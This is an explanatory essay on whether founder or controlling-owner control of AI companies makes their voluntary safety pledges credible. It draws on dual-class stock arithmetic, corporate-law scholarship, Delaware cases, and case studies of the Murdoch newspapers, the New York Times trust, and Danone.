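# Founder and owner control of AI companies, and whether it makes their safety pledges credible

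## How owners control a company, and what makes a pledge credible

Founder control means that a company's founders hold enough votes to decide who runs it, often while owning a much smaller share of its value. This is common among technology companies, and several frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have a version of it. In some labs, a nonprofit or a trust also has a say in choosing directors. The same companies publish safety pledges, which are statements that they will or will not do something to limit harm from their AI. A pledge can be one sentence about weapons or a safety framework, which is a long policy stating which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

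Companies make most of these pledges voluntarily and can withdraw them. People disagree about whether a pledge is safer with one controlling owner, who can defend it against everyone else, or with thousands of owners, none of whom can decide anything alone. Economists and corporate lawyers have argued over a similar question since at least the 1980s, mostly with workers and investors in mind, and their arguments apply to AI with some adjustment.

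### Shares, votes and boards

A share usually carries a claim on money and a vote. Someone who owns 1% of the shares gets 1% of any dividend, and 1% of the price if someone buys the whole company. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than running the business themselves. The board appoints the chief executive, can fire them, and approves large decisions. Shareholders also vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, the founding document that sets out each kind of share and its rights. The board or the chief executive can usually adopt or drop a safety pledge without asking shareholders, who influence it mainly through their power to choose directors.

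A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to decide the outcome of shareholder votes. When ownership is dispersed, no investor can do this alone. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Court of Chancery has confirmed that the holders of a majority of the votes may elect the entire board. Less than half can be enough in practice if the remaining votes are scattered, and Delaware's judges use no fixed percentage to determine control.

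Even a famous founder can run a private start-up without controlling it, because the venture capital firms that fund start-ups usually take seats on the board and preferred shares, which carry extra rights. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how these investors gain influence over budgets, the hiring and firing of senior managers, and whether to sell the company.

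Dual-class stock is the usual way for founders to take outside money and keep control. The company issues two or more kinds of share with different votes, commonly ten votes for insiders and one for the public. Suppose insiders hold a fraction *x* of all the stock. They have 10*x* votes against the public's 1 − *x*, so they hold a majority when

10*x* > 1 − *x*, which means *x* > 1/11.

Insiders whose shares carry ten votes each can outvote all other shareholders with just over one eleventh of the stock, or about 9.1%. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2018) gives the example of a company with 1,000 shares, in which 91 insider shares carry 910 votes and the other 909 shares carry 909. With *k* votes per insider share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 16.7% of the stock for five votes and a third for two. The gap between a controller's share of the votes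 and share of the economic value is called the voting wedge.

The gap between a founder's share of the votes and share of the company can grow as the founder sells stock. Many charters turn a ten-vote share into an ordinary one when the founder transfers it. If a founder holds 40 ten-vote shares and the public holds 60 ordinary ones, the founder owns 40% of the company and has 400 of 460 votes, or 87%. After selling half the stake, the founder owns 20% of the company and still has 200 of 280 votes, or 71%. If the sold shares had kept their ten votes each, the founder would have dropped to 43.5% of the votes and lost the majority.

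Some companies separate votes from ownership even further. In 2017 Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, sold shares with no votes to the public. Its two founders had 89% of the votes with about 36% of the stock, and Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that each could sell down to roughly 1.4% of the stock without the pair losing its voting majority. Ford Motor Company's charter gives the founding family 40% of the votes however little stock it owns, and by early 2015 the family owned 1.78%.

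A sunset clause is a charter rule that ends special voting rights after a set time or event, such as the founder's death or departure. How much it limits a founder depends on the wording. The games company Zynga tied its clause to the voting power of its high-vote shares, and its founder could have cut his stake to about 0.15% before triggering it.

Founders did not always get such terms. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), once private funding was plentiful, companies listed on the stock market to let early backers cash in, rather than to raise money in a way that diluted the founder's stake. Google's successful listing in 2004 then showed that investors would accept unequal voting rights. Bebchuk and Kastiel report that 1% of newly listed US companies had dual-class stock in 2005, compared with 22% in 2017.

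An owner with a majority of the votes also faces fewer stock exchange rules about the board. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq normally require most of a company's directors to be independent of it. They waive that rule, and the rules on independent pay and nominating committees, for a "controlled company", in which a single person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Some controlled companies choose to keep an independent majority anyway.

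Several labs have also chosen to be public benefit corporations, an unusual legal form for for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires directors of these companies to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Although this changes what directors may consider, it does not change who elects them.

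### What it takes for a pledge to be credible

A pledge is credible if the company will keep it even when breaking it would be profitable. A lab loses no revenue by keeping a promise not to sell something nobody wants to buy, so observers learn nothing when it keeps that promise. This definition is close to one in Shleifer and Summers's *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), which argues that people will rely on a company's unwritten promises only if they trust its owners to keep them even when breaking them would make the company more valuable.

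A pledge can fail under outside pressure, when investors, a bidder, a large customer, a government or staff with better offers elsewhere make it so hard to keep that the people in charge give way or lose their positions to people who will. It can fail without such pressure if the controller stops believing in it or comes to want something else more. It can also fail when control passes, through death, a sale or a family quarrel, to someone who never made the promise.

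Concentrated control strongly protects a safety pledge from shareholder pressure. It does not stop the controlling owner from having a change of mind, and it may make that risk worse by leaving nobody in a position to object. If control passes to someone else, the pledge's survival depends on who that person is. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a founder yielded to pressure or had a change of mind, since a founder who gives in to competition has good reason to describe the decision as a reassessment of the evidence.

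### The keep-or-break model

A small model makes the role of ownership clearer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it estimates nothing about any real company.

Keeping a pledge costs the company *C* in lost value. The controller owns a share *a* of the stock and so personally loses *aC*. The controller also values the pledge at *M*, meaning the most that he or she would give up to see it kept. The controller keeps the pledge when

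*M* > *aC*.

Suppose keeping a safety pledge costs a company $10 billion. A controller who owns 2% of the company loses $200 million by keeping the pledge, and one who owns 40% loses $4 billion. If both have a sincere attachment to the mission that is worth $1 billion to them, the 2% owner keeps the pledge and the 40% owner breaks it. The 2% owner can afford to act on that attachment because the other shareholders bear the remaining $9.8 billion.

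The same discount applies to selfish aims. Bebchuk and Kastiel use an almost identical inequality to describe private benefits of control, which are whatever a controller gains from control that other shareholders do not share, whether money, fame or the pursuit of a personal vision. In their example, the controller can gain $100 million privately through an action that damages the company. A controller with 25% of the stock holds back once the damage exceeds $400 million, but with 5% the threshold is $2 billion. The threshold rises faster as the stake shrinks. Going from 30% to 25% raises it by about $67 million, while going from 10% to 5% raises it by $1 billion.

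Breaking a safety pledge may also bring the controller private benefits, *B*, such as the glory of building some system before anyone else. The controller then keeps the pledge when *M* > *aC* + *B*. When *a* is very small, the financial term *aC* nearly vanishes, and the decision depends on whether the controller cares more about the pledge or about the private benefits of breaking it. Outsiders can often look up *a* in a company filing, but they have to guess at *M* and *B*.

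A hired chief executive under dispersed ownership may well own 2% or less too, so a small stake alone does not set founders apart. The difference is that shareholders can fire the hired executive. An executive who would be fired for keeping the pledge will keep it only if he or she values it at more than $200 million plus whatever the job is worth. Shareholders can also fire an executive who wastes $10 billion on vanity.

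The model leaves out several factors. Breaking a pledge can drive away staff or customers, which lowers the net cost of keeping it. A lab that must raise billions every year needs willing investors, even if they have no votes. Nobody knows *C* in advance, so a founder and investors who share the same values may still disagree about what a pledge will cost.

### The case for a controller

Shleifer and Summers wrote during the takeover wave of the 1980s, when a bidder could buy a company against its managers' wishes and replace them. They argue that a company runs largely on promises that nobody can write down in full. For example, a young employee accepts low pay in return for better pay later, or a supplier buys equipment that is useful to only one customer. These promises benefit shareholders at first, because people work harder and invest more when they expect fair treatment. Once the work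 is done and the equipment is in place, shareholders would often gain by breaking them.

The standard explanation in economics for why anyone keeps such a promise is reputation. Managers behave well today so that people will deal with them later. Shleifer and Summers thought this too weak, because reputation stops working when future dealings are no longer worth much, as in a company in permanent decline. (A lab whose leaders expect one decisive breakthrough might reason the same way.) They argue instead that shareholders do best to find or train people who really are trustworthy, put them in charge, and entrench them so that the shareholders themselves cannot reverse the choice when it becomes expensive. Their examples include a family business whose children grow up believing in the company's obligations, and a manager who reaches the top after 20 or 30 years of help from colleagues.

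A hostile takeover undoes the arrangement because the bidder made no promises to workers and suppliers. The bidder removes the managers who did, and pays shareholders a premium out of what workers and suppliers lose. In the paper's example, a company has $70 of payroll, $10 of yearly profit and a market value of $100. If loyal managers overpay the staff by 5%, profit falls by $3.50 and the company's value falls by 35%. A fairly modest promise can thus make a company a target, and only managers "entrenched enough to retain their jobs" can make promises that last.

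This is about as good an argument as exists for founder control of AI companies, but it fits them imperfectly in two ways. First, workers and suppliers give a company something in exchange for its promises, so shareholders have a reason to want trustworthy managers. The public gives an AI lab nothing comparable, except through employees, customers and regulators who care about safety. Second, managers are selected differently. Shleifer and Summers relied on long public careers to expose impostors ("There are no lifetime moles"), whereas a founder starts at the top and may win permanent control before ever having to keep a promise that is expensive to keep.

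In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) describe a slower danger they call amoral drift, the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. A bidder may offer a premium for a "clean" company, planning to make it more profitable by making it "dirty". Many shareholders would rather it stayed clean, but each holds a tiny fraction of the votes. Each therefore knows that their own decision won't settle the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who expect such a bid make the company dirty first to keep their jobs. ProMarket, the University of Chicago's economics publication, notes that this result assumes shareholders judge an action only by its consequences. It also notes that preventing hostile takeovers, which dual-class stock does, would stop the drift.

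Voting control does not protect a lab from everyone, however. *Harvard Law Review*'s chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that labs have guarded against shareholders but remain exposed to "superstakeholders", its term for scarce engineers and large technology suppliers who hold a stake in future profits. Voting control cannot stop an engineer from resigning. The chapter's main example is OpenAI, where pressure from staff and Microsoft brought back chief executive Sam Altman days after the board fired him in November 2023.

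The other main defense of founder control concerns judgment. Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, ask why founders insist on control even when they have no wish to exploit anybody. Their answer is that a founder may see value which others cannot verify. Investors watching a late and over-budget project cannot tell whether the founder is incompetent, unlucky or right, and they will be inclined to stop it. Control lets the founder carry on. Henry Ford is their illustration. Investors controlled his first company, wanted cars to sell at once, and closed it when he kept perfecting the design. In his second company they replaced him. At the Ford Motor Company he insisted on control, and built one of the great industrial successes. (Goshen and Hamdani add that the second company, renamed Cadillac, did well without him. Ford's story shows why founders want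 control, and does not show that founders are usually right.)

This helps a safety pledge only when the founder believes that caution will be profitable in the long run and investors do not. In the model's terms, they disagree about *C*. Goshen and Hamdani define an idiosyncratic vision as a plan that the founder sincerely expects to earn above-market returns, which all shareholders then receive in proportion to their holdings. They exclude personal satisfaction, fame and political power. Their theory therefore supports a founder who thinks safety is good business, but does not support one who knowingly gives up profit for it. Their central case is also a controller who owns a large part of the equity, rather than a founder with 2%.

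### The case against

Bebchuk and Kastiel compare three kinds of company. In a widely held company, managers own little but can lose their jobs. A majority owner cannot lose control but bears most of the financial loss from their own mistakes. A controller with a small stake faces neither restraint. Bebchuk and Kastiel examine how this affects particular decisions, and several of their examples seem relevant to AI companies. Such a controller might stay on as chief executive after ceasing to be the right person, expand the company to gain influence, or steer opportunities to another company that the controller owns outright. The controller might also choose a strategy that costs shareholders money but builds the controller's legacy or "would move the world in a direction that he favors". Both a costly safety mission and a reckless race to build the most powerful system fit that description.

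They judge control by its effect on shareholder value, as do the studies they cite, which link wide wedges between voting power and ownership to lower company value. (Bebchuk also served as an expert in litigation over a plan that would have let Facebook's founder sell most of his shares and keep control.) None of this shows that controllers break promises to the public more often than other people do, but the lack of restraint they describe applies to those promises too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) similarly criticizes founder-chief executives who pursue a "costly, fanciful vision" that raises their personal impact and exposes the company to excessive risk.

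A simpler objection is that a founder who can keep a promise alone can also drop it alone. A promise binds when breaking it requires the consent of someone who might refuse. If a founder can release the company from its pledge at any time, the pledge only describes what the founder currently intends. The founder can also use the same power that was used to resist investors against people who object to the reversal. Directors and senior staff are best placed to object, but many of them owe their positions to the founder.

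Dispersed ownership can slow a company's retreat from a pledge. A chief executive who wants to abandon a pledge may need to persuade directors who do not depend on him or her, and may face investors who bought shares partly because of it. It is unclear how much this protects the pledge, since the dispersed owners may themselves demand that the company abandon it.

Both camps think that an entrenched controller with a small stake can ignore the other shareholders. But Shleifer and Summers assume that owners have picked someone trustworthy to entrench, while Bebchuk and Kastiel assume someone of ordinary self-interest. The credibility of an AI lab's pledge therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can tell which sort of person controls the lab, and on whether that person stays the same after ten years and a great deal of money.

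### Who can enforce a pledge

Company law gives the public very little power to enforce a safety pledge. Directors owe fiduciary duties (legal duties of care and loyalty) to the corporation and its shareholders. When shareholders complain, judges usually apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted in good faith and were properly informed, and leaves a decision alone if it had any rational business purpose. A board can nearly always give such a purpose for keeping an expensive safety pledge, since accidents are costly and customers value trust, but it can also cite competition as a reason to drop the pledge.

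The Delaware Court of Chancery's 2010 decision in *eBay v. Newmark* showed the limits. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, and did not want to make more money from it. eBay bought a 28.4% stake in 2004, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted several defenses, including a rights plan, or poison pill, which penalizes anyone who acquires more than a set portion of the shares. They said they feared that eBay would one day buy out their heirs and end craigslist's public-service culture.

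The judge struck down the pill because he found that Newmark and Buckmaster had acted to punish eBay and had not shown how their culture produced value for stockholders. He ruled that because they had chosen a for-profit company and taken eBay's money, they could not use a pill to defend a policy of openly refusing to maximize the company's value: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He also cancelled an issue of new stock, but upheld a change to board elections that took away eBay's guaranteed seat.

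The judge refused to let the two men bind whoever came after them. He observed that they could preserve the culture for as long as they held their joint majority, and that nobody could have objected had they been the only stockholders. The ruling is therefore narrower than the ban on putting a mission before profit that people often take it to be. Delaware law gives a founder with a pledge fairly wide room to resist outside pressure, but much less room to protect the pledge against a change of controller. Founders who say their principles will be profitable also get deference that founders who openly put principle before profit may not.

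Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation three years later. Directors of such a company can give weight to a mission without claiming that it serves profit. Under the Delaware Code, they owe no duty to any person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A person harmed by a lab's model, or alarmed by a withdrawn pledge, cannot sue over the directors' duty to balance stockholders' interests with the public benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can, which for a private lab worth $500 billion would mean a $10 billion holding. In a listed company the threshold is the lower of 2% and $2 million of stock, so far more stockholders could sue if the lab were listed.

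Few investors of either size have a reason to sue for more safety and less profit, and any who did would face the business judgment rule, under which courts usually defer to directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that this corporate form protects directors who favor a mission more than it compels other directors to pursue one.

*Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that judges should review decisions more closely wherever a controller with a small stake can remove the directors, even when a decision involves no obvious conflict of interest. That would protect other shareholders, but it would help the public only where the public and those shareholders wanted the same thing. Beyond company law, some pledges can fall under contracts, consumer protection rules or the new AI safety statutes.

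### Five questions for every case

A controller's character and a company's charter are hard to judge in the abstract. How the company acted when a promise became expensive to keep is better evidence. Five questions help assess this, and they are the same for a newspaper, an oil company and an AI lab.

1. **Who could change the pledge?** This means the person or body with the actual power, which may differ from whoever signed it.
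2. **Who did change it, if anyone?** A founder's reversal, a new owner's decision and a board's surrender are different failures, even when the new wording is identical.
3. **Under what pressure?** A pledge that lapsed with nobody pushing says more about the controller than one that gave way to a takeover bid or a threatened walkout.
4. **Who could have stopped the change?** Someone with a veto counts for more than someone with a right to complain, and it matters whether the controller could have dismissed them.
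5. **What did keeping the pledge cost, and who paid?** A promise kept for free is weak evidence. One kept at a cost of billions is stronger, though less so if the controller owned 2% of the company and other people bore the rest.

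## The Murdoch newspapers: a controlling owner's promises and a contested succession

Rupert Murdoch, the founder of the media group News Corporation, twice bought a famous newspaper company by promising not to interfere with its editors. He bought The Times and The Sunday Times of London in 1981, and Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, in 2007. Both times, people on the selling side worried about what he would do, and he agreed to let outsiders veto the dismissal of editors. These outsiders were mission guardians, people with power over a company but no ordinary financial stake in it, whose job is to protect its stated purpose. A top editor left within about a year of each purchase.

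Murdoch made his promises of editorial independence when he needed something from other people, and was supposed to keep them after he got it. AI safety pledges are similar in this respect.

### Buying The Times

By 1980 the two London papers were losing a lot of money for their owner, the Thomson Organisation, mainly because of disputes with the print unions. In October Thomson announced that it would close them the following March unless it found a buyer. *Media Policy*, a chapter from the Leveson public inquiry into the British press, records seven serious approaches. One rival offered more than Murdoch but would not commit to keeping the papers going. Murdoch won over a vetting committee, which included both papers' editors, with undertakings on independence.

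Murdoch already owned The Sun and the News of the World, so he also needed the consent of the trade secretary, John Biffen. Biffen could have referred the deal to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the competition regulator, but he approved it himself on 27 January 1981, with eight conditions.

*Invitation to Comment*, published 40 years later by DCMS, the government department for media, sets out the conditions. Six independent national directors would sit on the board of the papers' holding company. A majority of them had to approve the appointment or dismissal of either editor, and they would settle any dispute between an editor and the owner. The editors would control political comment and instruct, hire and fire journalists.

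Biffen made Murdoch's promises hard to escape. The rules on independence went into the articles of association, a company's internal rulebook, and any change to them needed the minister's consent. Anyone knowingly involved in breaching a condition could go to prison for up to two years. A voluntary safety pledge has no comparable legal backing. Jonathan Aitken, a Conservative MP who opposed the sale, was still unimpressed by Murdoch's assurances. He told the House of Commons that Murdoch had strewn such assurances around the world "like confetti" and that far too many had proved worthless.

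### The editor who resigned

Murdoch moved Harold Evans, the much-admired editor of The Sunday Times, to The Times. Evans gave his account of what followed under oath at the Leveson Inquiry's *Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012* (2012). He said Murdoch was the kind of owner an editor would want for six months, but that this changed in the autumn of 1981, when Britain was in recession and Margaret Thatcher's government was unpopular. Murdoch was furious when Evans ran an article on the British economy by the Nobel prizewinner James Tobin. He summoned staff behind Evans's back and told one of them that the paper should attack the Russians more. The managing director sent Evans a two-page rebuke for printing official figures showing that the recession was continuing. Evans also said he asked for a budget for a year and never got one. By his count, Murdoch broke all five of the guarantees he had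 given.

Others explained Evans's departure differently. Ascherson's *Cross Words*, a review in the London Review of Books, quotes a history of the paper that blames expensive changes and new appointments that split the staff. Early in 1982 the deputy editor and the managing editor both offered to resign, and Murdoch asked Evans to go instead. Ponsford (2012), in *Sir Harold Evans* for the trade magazine Press Gazette, reported that Murdoch told the Leveson Inquiry he had never tried to influence The Times's editorial line, and that he removed Evans because he had heard of an "insurrection" among the staff.

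Nobody can establish the motive now, and both explanations may be partly true. The accounts agree much more on how Evans left. Murdoch could not dismiss him without the national directors' approval, so he asked him to resign. Time's *Evans is out in London* describes a four-day farce in which Murdoch announced that Evans had resigned and Evans insisted that he was still editor. Evans left on 15 March 1982, with a payoff reported at about $450,000. The national directors' remaining task was to approve his successor.

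Two weeks earlier, according to Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, Aitken had told Biffen that the guarantees were unenforceable and that the owner might well fire an editor. Biffen disagreed. After Evans left, Biffen told MPs that nobody had broken any condition. He said that if Evans thought Murdoch was forcing him out, he "was under no obligation to resign" and could have taken his case to the national directors (Hansard, 1982).

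Biffen was right about the text, but its protections depended on an editor staying to fight an owner who controlled his budget and no longer wanted him. The national directors were more effective when they had a formal act to reverse. Early in 1982 the company tried to transfer ownership of the newspapers' titles to another Murdoch company. Evans said only two of the nine directors were present for the board decision. He and the editor of The Sunday Times protested, the national directors rejected the decision, and Murdoch had to undo it.

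### Forty-one years of conditions

The conditions later had some effect, despite what happened to Evans. In December 2012 another editor of The Times, James Harding, resigned, saying it was clear to him that News Corp wanted someone new. This time the national directors refused to accept the company's nominees for The Times and The Sunday Times, because they suspected a plan to merge the papers. The two men spent nine months as "acting" editors before the directors interviewed them, obtained written assurances and dropped their objection. Ofcom, the media regulator, describes the episode in its 2021 advice to the government, *Application by News Corp UK and Ireland Limited to release the Undertakings*.

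Ofcom also drew on Murdoch's own words. In 2007 he told a parliamentary committee that "the law" prevented him from instructing the editors of The Times and The Sunday Times. Of The Sun, which had no such conditions, he said that any politician who wanted his views need only read its editorials. This is a rare chance to compare one controlling owner's behavior with and without a binding promise, although the papers were very different products. Ofcom concluded that the directors had been "some constraint", and added that nobody could know what would have happened without them.

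The conditions ended because the government agreed to lift them. In 2019 it let the two papers share journalists and replaced the conditions with new undertakings that kept most of the old protections. About 18 months later the company applied for full release, arguing that print sales were falling, the pandemic had made things worse, and none of its competitors bore similar costs. Both editors supported the application, and the independent national directors wrote that the undertakings were no longer relevant. The objections came from four individuals and one campaign group.

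As substitutes, the company offered to write similar protections into the editors' contracts and set up a new independent committee to settle disputes. Ofcom noted that the company could later amend the contracts or dissolve the committee, but still advised that releasing it from its promises was unlikely to harm the public interest, mostly because readers had plenty of other news sources. The culture secretary released the company on 10 February 2022, in a statement published as the UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022). She cited a finding by the competition regulator that release would significantly improve the company's finances, which suggests that keeping the promises had been expensive.

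The pledge lasted in some form for 41 years, and throughout that time the controlling owner could not change it alone. A minister could change it, and eventually did so at the owner's request. The editors and the national directors were best placed to object to the release, but they had endorsed it.

### The Wall Street Journal's special committee

The Bancroft family had controlled Dow Jones for a century before News Corp.'s bid, in later years through dual-class stock. The Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008) describes the company under them as scrupulous about ethics. They look a lot like the entrenched, trustworthy owners whom Shleifer and Summers hoped to find. But a controlling owner who can block hostile bids is also free to accept an offer it likes. World Screen's *Bancrofts Agree to Support News Corp. Bid* reported on 1 August 2007 that Bancroft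 holders with 37% of the voting stock had agreed to a $5.6 billion takeover.

The family asked for safeguards as part of the sale, and News Corp agreed to a five-member special committee. According to Article & Journal Resources' *Meet the Editorial Committee* (2007), the committee had to approve the hiring or removal of the Journal's managing editor, the editor of its opinion pages, and the managing editor of the company's newswire. Those editors had sole power over news decisions and over hiring and firing their staff, within budgets set by News Corp. They could appeal to the committee in a dispute, and the committee could go to court to enforce its decisions.

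The deal closed in December 2007, and the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned in April 2008. Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism, relayed a magazine report that the Journal's new publisher, Robert Thomson, and Dow Jones's new chief executive, Les Hinton, had told him they would prefer to choose their own editor. The committee knew nothing of this until 21 April, when Murdoch telephoned each member. It protested that being told afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement", but said it had found no practical way to "unresign" Brauchli.

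Brauchli maintained that a voluntary resignation was not a matter for the committee. His farewell letter, published by Talking Biz News, said that the new management had scrupulously avoided imposing political or business views on the coverage. Because he was leaving with compensation, the letter is only weak evidence that Murdoch had not dictated what the Journal printed. But Murdoch did get around his promise about who chooses the editor.

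CJR's writer found it stunning that expensive lawyers could draft a 7,000-word agreement without considering that an editor might resign. The omission is more surprising because Evans had resigned 26 years earlier. The agreement would have avoided much of the problem if it had treated any editor's departure as a dismissal until the committee had spoken to the editor alone.

The committee still had its veto over the successor and said it would use it fully. In May it approved Thomson, the publisher Murdoch had appointed, as CJR reported. When a phone-hacking scandal hit Murdoch's British papers three years later, Poynter (2011), a journalism institute, noted that the committee had not spoken publicly since May 2008. The committee then issued a statement calling the affair "deeply concerning". Each member was receiving $100,000 a year, according to Fox Business' *Dow Jones panel concerned about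 hacking scandal*. The committee got very little out of its veto compared with the national directors, who used a similar one to hold up two appointments for nine months in 2013.

### The fight over the family trust

Murdoch's family trust held 38.4% of News Corp's votes in 2021, and because no outside shareholder had more than 5%, Ofcom treated the trust as the papers' proprietor. The trust was irrevocable. AdNews' *Lachlan emerges intact from Murdoch family trust dispute* (2025) explains that after Murdoch's death, four of his children, Prudence, Elisabeth, Lachlan and James, would share control of its votes. Murdoch had chosen Lachlan to run the business, but the other three objected to parts of its direction and together could have outvoted Lachlan.

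In 2023 Murdoch tried to change the trust to put Lachlan in charge. The trust was irrevocable, but its terms allowed amendments made in good faith and for the sole benefit of the heirs. Three of those heirs fought the plan in a closed court in Nevada and won in December 2024. The ruling called the attempt a "carefully crafted charade" carried out in "bad faith", according to The Independent's *Murdoch family settles succession battle over media empire*.

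Nine months after their victory, Prudence, Elisabeth and James sold their interests for $1.1 billion each under a settlement announced on 8 September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a new family holding company would have about 36.2% of the voting shares in Fox Corporation, which owns Fox News, and 33.1% of those in News Corp. Lachlan has sole control of these votes, and the trust's term now runs through 2050, according to TheWrap's *Murdochs Resolve Family Trust Succession Dispute, Ending Years-Long Legal Battle*. The three siblings also accepted a long-term ban on buying shares in either company.

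A court upheld the trust's original terms, but a purchase later undid them. Evans and Brauchli also had a protection that Murdoch could not simply take away, and each left with a payment. Such safeguards last only as long as their holders want to keep them. The newspapers' readers, who arguably had the most to lose, held none of these rights and had no say in whether they were given up.

Murdoch's record also suggests that a controller will defend the promises he values himself. Other people required the editorial undertakings from him as a condition of a purchase. He himself seems to have cared about the companies' political direction. Bloomberg's *Murdoch’s $3.3 Billion Succession Deal Hands Lachlan Control* (2025) reported that the settlement ensures that Fox News and the other outlets keep their conservative slant. In the keep-or-break model, *M*, the value he placed on the promise, was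 probably low for editors' independence and very high for the succession, though an outsider reading only the signed documents would have guessed the reverse.

### When heirs take over

One family's quarrel is weak evidence about heirs in general. Economists have studied how large numbers of companies perform after a relative takes the top job, but none of the studies below examines whether heirs keep their predecessors' promises.

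*Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2006) examined 335 changes of chief executive at listed US companies with concentrated ownership or a founding family still involved. In 122 of them, the new chief executive was related to the old one, to the founder or to a large shareholder. Within three years, these companies' operating return on assets was 14% lower than at companies that appointed an unrelated chief executive (8.6% instead of 10%, for example). Their ratio of market value to accounting value was 16% lower. The declines came largely from companies whose heirs had not attended a selective college, which fell behind by around 25% on both measures.

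Such comparisons can mislead, because a family may be more likely to appoint an heir when a company is heading for trouble, or when it is doing so well that anyone could run it. *Inside the Family Firm* (Bennedsen, Nielsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2007) addresses this problem with data on more than 5,000 Danish successions. Departing chief executives whose first child was a boy were more likely to hand over to a relative, and a baby's sex should not otherwise affect a company's profits decades later. Using only the differences in succession linked to the first child's sex, the paper estimates that a family succession cuts operating return on assets by at least four percentage points.

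More recent work suggests that heirs underperform because of how their families prepare them. Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson (2025), in *Underperformance in Family Successions*, studied about 2,400 successions at Norwegian family-controlled companies, most of them far smaller than a listed media group. Heirs who came from jobs elsewhere did as well as unrelated professionals. The whole performance gap came from heirs who already worked at the company, at least 45% of whom had never worked full-time anywhere else. Kustec and colleagues think these heirs absorb the family's beliefs and its way of doing business, and are slower to change course.

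If Shleifer and Summers were right about family businesses, the upbringing that makes an heir a mediocre manager might also make the heir reliable about keeping the founder's promises. No published study has tested this, and the same upbringing would preserve the founder's bad ideas just as well. The existing studies also concern who runs a company, but a family can inherit the votes and hire a professional manager. Who holds the votes may matter more for an AI company's safety pledge than who manages the company.

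### The Ochs-Sulzberger trust

The usual counterexample is The New York Times, which Adolph Ochs's family has controlled since he bought it in 1896. According to The New York Times Company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), a family trust holds 94.6% of the Class B shares, which the public cannot trade and which elect about 70% of the board. By the share counts in the company's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the trust owns only 1.3% of all its stock. If protecting the paper's independence cost the company $100 million, the trust's share of the loss would be about $1.3 million. The family as a whole would lose more, because more than 80 members hold shares of their own.

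The trust's stated purpose is to maintain the paper's editorial independence and integrity, and to keep it "entirely fearless, free of ulterior influence and unselfishly devoted to the public welfare". The phrase comes from Ochs's will. Several rules support it:

- The trustees must keep the Class B shares and vote against any deal that would pass control to someone else, unless they decide that the purpose itself is best served by a sale. They cannot amend the rule about keeping the shares.
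- Every action needs six of the eight trustees. The trustees appoint four of their own number and the family elects the other four.
- Under a separate family agreement, Class B shares turn into ordinary ones before they reach an outside buyer. In a merger, the family receives the same price per share as everybody else.
- The trust lasts until 21 years after the death of the last of the relevant descendants who were alive in December 2000. If one of them was an infant then and lives to 85, that will be around 2106.

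The Ochs-Sulzberger family has already kept its control united through a succession, which the Murdochs failed to do. In 1990 the trust that Ochs had created ended automatically, and control went to his four grandchildren. They could have split the shares, but in 1997 they put them into the new trust together. All four have since died, and Ochs's great-great-grandson A.G. Sulzberger is now publisher and chairman.

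The family's control also faced a financial test in early 2009, when advertising was collapsing and the company suspended its dividend and borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at about 14% interest. The family went without its dividends and kept control. This is decent evidence that the trust has protected family ownership even when this cost the family money, but much weaker evidence about editorial independence, which can't be judged from a list of shareholders. A reputation for independence also sells subscriptions, so in most years the paper's purpose doesn't conflict with its profits.

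The rules probably explain more of the difference between the two families than character does, though character may well be part of it. Ochs's heirs inherited a purpose from their own founder and had every reason to be proud of it, while Murdoch's undertakings came from worried sellers and a minister who wanted to avoid a row. But the Bancrofts also seem to have felt responsible for their newspaper, and they still sold it. Under the Sulzberger family's rules, no single member has a decisive vote that a rival could buy or that one relative could use to shut out the rest. Selling Class B shares separately earns no premium, and if a bidder offers a high price for the whole company, the trustees are instructed to vote no. The settlement at the Murdoch companies instead gave the family's votes to one man.

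The Ochs-Sulzberger rules also have a weakness. Six trustees can decide that a sale would serve the paper's independence, and the terms the company describes give no outsider a veto over that decision.

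## Danone, BP and Ben & Jerry's: pledges at companies with dispersed owners

The Ochs-Sulzberger family could go without dividends and keep its newspaper because nobody could outvote it. Danone, the French food company, and BP, the British oil company, both had dispersed owners when they made much-publicized commitments in 2020. Unilever, the consumer goods group that bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, also had dispersed owners, but it had given responsibility for part of the brand's social mission to people it could not fire.

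### Danone's mission and its chief executive

A French law of 2019 lets a company become a *société à mission* by writing a social purpose and goals into its statutes, the French equivalent of a charter, and appointing a committee to check its progress. On 26 June 2020 Danone became the first listed company to take this status, with more than 99% of the votes cast in favor. Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive, told shareholders they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits.

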